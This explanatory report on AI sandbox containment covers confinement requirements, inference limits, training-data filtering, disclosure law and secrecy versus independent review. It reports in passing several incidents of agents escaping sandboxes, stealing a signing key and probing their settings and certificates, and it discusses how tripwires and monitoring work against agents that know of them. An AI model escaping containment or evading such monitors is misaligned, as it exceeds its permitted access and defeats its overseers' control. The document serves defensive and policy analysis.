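*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) turned this kind of confinement into a list of requirements for a sandbox to hold artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. The sandbox should have no unintended channels in either direction. The system should therefore not be able to access the internet, read deleted files from a disk, or store anything that lasts from one test to the next. Tests running at the same time should not be able to communicate. In 2026, OpenAI's package service allowed both storage that lasted between tests and communication between simultaneous tests. The sandbox should also have tripwires,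 which are checks that shut the system down if it misbehaves, and the system should not be able to inspect them in detail.

In a second paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) listed what to keep from the system, including personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and cybersecurity, and the manuals for its software and hardware. The least demanding precaution is to filter the data that researchers supply. A more demanding one is to let the system act only in a virtual environment with few clues about the outside, such as an Atari game. The strictest is to run all of its computation inside a virtual world, with a mathematical guarantee that a full description of that world would reveal nothing significant about ours. They doubted that anyone could prove such a guarantee.

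Babcock and colleagues knew that this sounded like "security through obscurity", a dismissive term for relying on a secret design. They answered that researchers control everything a contained AI learns from, whereas an ordinary attacker can learn from anywhere. The distinction is sound, but the operators of 2026 had no such control. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including technical manuals. An agent with an internet connection can look up whatever its training left out, and even without one it can examine its own machine. Babcock and colleagues conceded that a system able to run experiments might work out its environment "the hard way". AISI's OpenClaw agent did much the same by examining its settings files and certificates.

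The 2017 guidelines also recommend that developers publish the source code and documentation of their containment software, so that many independent experts can examine it. A language model will probably come across that documentation unless its developer removes it from the training data, although an AI that learns only from Atari games never will.

### How much a strong reasoner can infer

This kind of confinement assumes that a system can't work out much from the little it is given. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, attacked that assumption in a 2008 story, "That Alien Message", which puts humanity in the AI's position. The stars flicker in code for about a month and a half, at one bit per second. From this message and a few later ones, physicists work out the laws of the senders' world, and humanity eventually escapes into it without the senders suspecting anything. Yudkowsky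 added that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that observations have to suit the question. Two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. An observer who didn't know about the Earth would see two apples fall side by side without moving closer together, and would reasonably conclude that objects don't attract one another. Physicists needed purpose-built equipment to measure the force. titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. No reasoner could have extracted general relativity from the pictures, because nobody had programmed it into the graphics.

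This reply is convincing about the apple example but gives operators little reassurance, because an agent in a sandbox can choose what to examine, while the observer in the example has only the frames it receives. The agent can read the kernel version directly instead of inferring it from faint traces.

Secret random values are different, and here the limit on inference is exact. Suppose a key has 2ⁿ equally likely values and an observer has seen m bits of data that depend on it. Those m bits can take at most 2ᵐ forms, and the observer can have only one best guess for each form, so at most 2ᵐ of the 2ⁿ possible keys could ever be guessed correctly at the first try. When m is smaller than n, the chance of success is therefore at most

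2ᵐ / 2ⁿ = 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ.

If nothing the observer has seen depends on the key, m is zero and the chance of guessing the key is 2⁻ⁿ, however intelligent the observer is. The first message in Yudkowsky's story is 4,194,304 bits long, 32,768 times the length of a 128-bit key, but it wouldn't help in guessing the key if none of it depended on the key. Yudkowsky accepted this, noting that data can't convey information about something it isn't correlated with.

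The same formula shows why designs are easy to infer. Four relevant bits can be enough to identify one of 16 versions of a program, and much of what a program does depends on its version.

A key is safe from deduction only while nothing related to it is visible. The default value that OpenAI left in ExploitGym wasn't random, so agents could work out the flags. Many keys also leave traces when used. In public-key cryptography, for example, the published key completely determines the private one, and only the computation required stops anyone from deriving it. A reasoner that can't deduce a key may still find a flaw in the program that checks it.

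### Removing knowledge from training data

A developer who can't stop an agent from examining its machine might still keep it from knowing how to use what it finds. The best evidence on this comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject if its developer removes that subject from the training text. They chose knowledge related to biological weapons and tested for it with a public set of questions that experts had designed to be harmless in themselves.

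They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, about one in twelve of the total. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and those it classified as harmless were put back. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

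On the harder form of the test, which didn't let the models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens on the subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

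In the "open-book" test, whose result matters most for sandboxes, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. With the abstracts, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts from the models but not the ability to use them when supplied. A technique called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of chosen topics, stopped models from using the supplied text. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

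An agent can learn about a sandbox by inspecting it from inside. If a developer removed every mention of a kernel version from the training data, the agent could still read the version on its own machine, and an agent with internet access could look up that version's published flaws. The open-book test was easier than this in one way, because the researchers gave each model the right passage, while an agent has to find the information itself. The AISI experiment and the July incident suggest that current agents are good at finding it.

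Filtering could be more effective against an agent with no internet access. The hints in SandboxEscapeBench probably worked by helping Claude Opus 4.5 recall what it had learned in training. A model with nothing to recall would have to work out the attack itself. But material on how containers fail overlaps with material on how they work, and operators want coding agents to know how containers work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Knowledge of Linux and containers is spread through manuals, forums and source code, so a filter would have to remove a lot of material, which would probably make the model worse at its job.

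A developer's own internals fit that description much better. Few documents name its staff, describe its monitoring or report on its past incidents, and no customer needs the model to have read them. Removing them would have almost no downside, but the effect would be modest because it would protect only facts that an agent can't discover on the spot.

Model size seems unlikely to be an obstacle to filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of widely varying sizes by deleting individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered models performed on medicine as if they had been trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Neither study examined knowledge of computer infrastructure, so how well these results apply to it is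 a guess.

Planting false information looks less promising. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents rewritten to be full of false biology, expecting this to strengthen the effect of filtering. It brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text made them more familiar with the subject. An operator who seeded the web with false descriptions of its sandbox would probably have similar trouble, and the agent could check the descriptions against the sandbox itself.

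### What developers and testers keep to themselves

Developers already publish little about the internals of their systems. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering their training data, but none said precisely what they had filtered, how much, or how they had checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models and code but withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution. AISI didn't name the language model in its OpenClaw experiment, and SandboxEscapeBench leaves undisclosed flaws out of its public tasks.

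Descriptions of containment are similarly general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies and gave Anthropic 50% for how precisely it defined its containment measures. Anthropic had set out specific requirements in six categories for its second security level. For the third, which applied to its newest models at the time, it mostly described intended outcomes and gave examples such as "extreme isolation of weight storage". (A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who steals them has the model.)

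A company that gives only a vague description may be protecting a detailed plan or may not have one. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is a large part of the downside of secrecy.

### What the rules let companies withhold

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight.

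The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full text for five years. The redaction rule doesn't require it to show that text to anyone. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It can therefore hide its tripwires, but it would take a legal risk by publishing a false account of them.

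These grounds for redaction may seldom matter for deployment internals. The law requires a company to describe its approach to each subject, which the company can do without naming its container software or explaining what sets off an alarm, so it has little to redact.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or damage on a very large scale. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can also qualify, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.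 Many sandbox escapes would probably fall outside the definition.

The European Union relies more on its regulator. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a company that signs it to give the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must describe every safety measure and its limitations, every security measure and whom it is meant to stop, and the system prompt. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

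The regulator thus receives much of what a company in California could keep to itself, but the public is entitled to less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must give their technical documentation to the AI Office when it asks, but the code only recommends publishing it. Companies must also pass on reports by outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality obligations allow.

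### How such secrets end

In the July attack, Hugging Face lost both secret values and secret designs. It could revoke the stolen credentials, but it couldn't make anyone forget how its private code worked. It could only rewrite the code or make sure it was safe even if others knew how it worked.

An operator may also not know that a secret has leaked, as OpenAI didn't when agents stole its signing key. Anyone who relies on a secret design has to guess how long it will stay secret, and may keep relying on it after it is no longer secret.

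Companies sometimes disclose the internals of their own systems. To explain the incident, OpenAI had to say which package service it used, how its containers reached it and how its staff had handled the alerts. Later models may well learn all of this in training. The harm is small, because OpenAI has since changed these arrangements, and a company that fixes a weakness before describing it discloses only outdated information.

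### Withholding from the public and showing to reviewers

The argument for withholding details is strongest for monitoring. An agent usually can't observe the monitoring from inside its sandbox, so it could learn things from a published description that it had no other way to learn. The tripwires of Babcock and colleagues and OpenAI's decoys work better against an agent that doesn't know what to avoid. Publication also helps human attackers, who start outside the sandbox and must work to discover details that an agent inside can look up.

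A company can protect these details without keeping everything else secret. For example, it can disclose that it monitors its agents' network traffic, which reveals little, but withhold the exact threshold for an alarm, which would reveal much more. A threshold is also more like a password than a design, because the company can change it quickly if it leaks.

The argument for disclosure begins with the fact that people are bad at finding their own mistakes. Babcock and colleagues cite security writer Bruce Schneier's law, which holds that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves can't break. They concluded that only time and careful review by many independent experts could establish that a containment system was sound. Events in 2026 support this conclusion. SandboxEscapeBench's designers missed four ways out of their own tasks, and neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular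 knew that the tests they thought were offline had internet access.

A company might object that each additional reviewer is another person who could leak the design. This objection has some force, and Kerckhoffs gave the same reason for not relying on secret apparatus. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the design. With ten reviewers, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the company can permanently remove a flaw once a reviewer finds it, while a leak does serious damage only if the sandbox depended on nobody knowing how it worked. A sandbox with that weakness badly needs review.

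Confidential review also has a weakness, because the company usually sets the terms, as OpenAI did for METR's investigators. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* limits this control over outside model evaluators. Companies must give enough evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the written reasoning of both, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

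This access is to the model, though, so an evaluator could test it thoroughly without seeing the sandboxes where its developer runs it. The code separately provides for independent security reviews, whose reports also go to the AI Office.

The code also bars companies from training their models on an evaluator's inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluator's permission, so that tests don't end up in training data. An evaluator can therefore show a company how it tests for escapes without teaching the next model what the test looks like, provided the company keeps track of where the test transcripts go.
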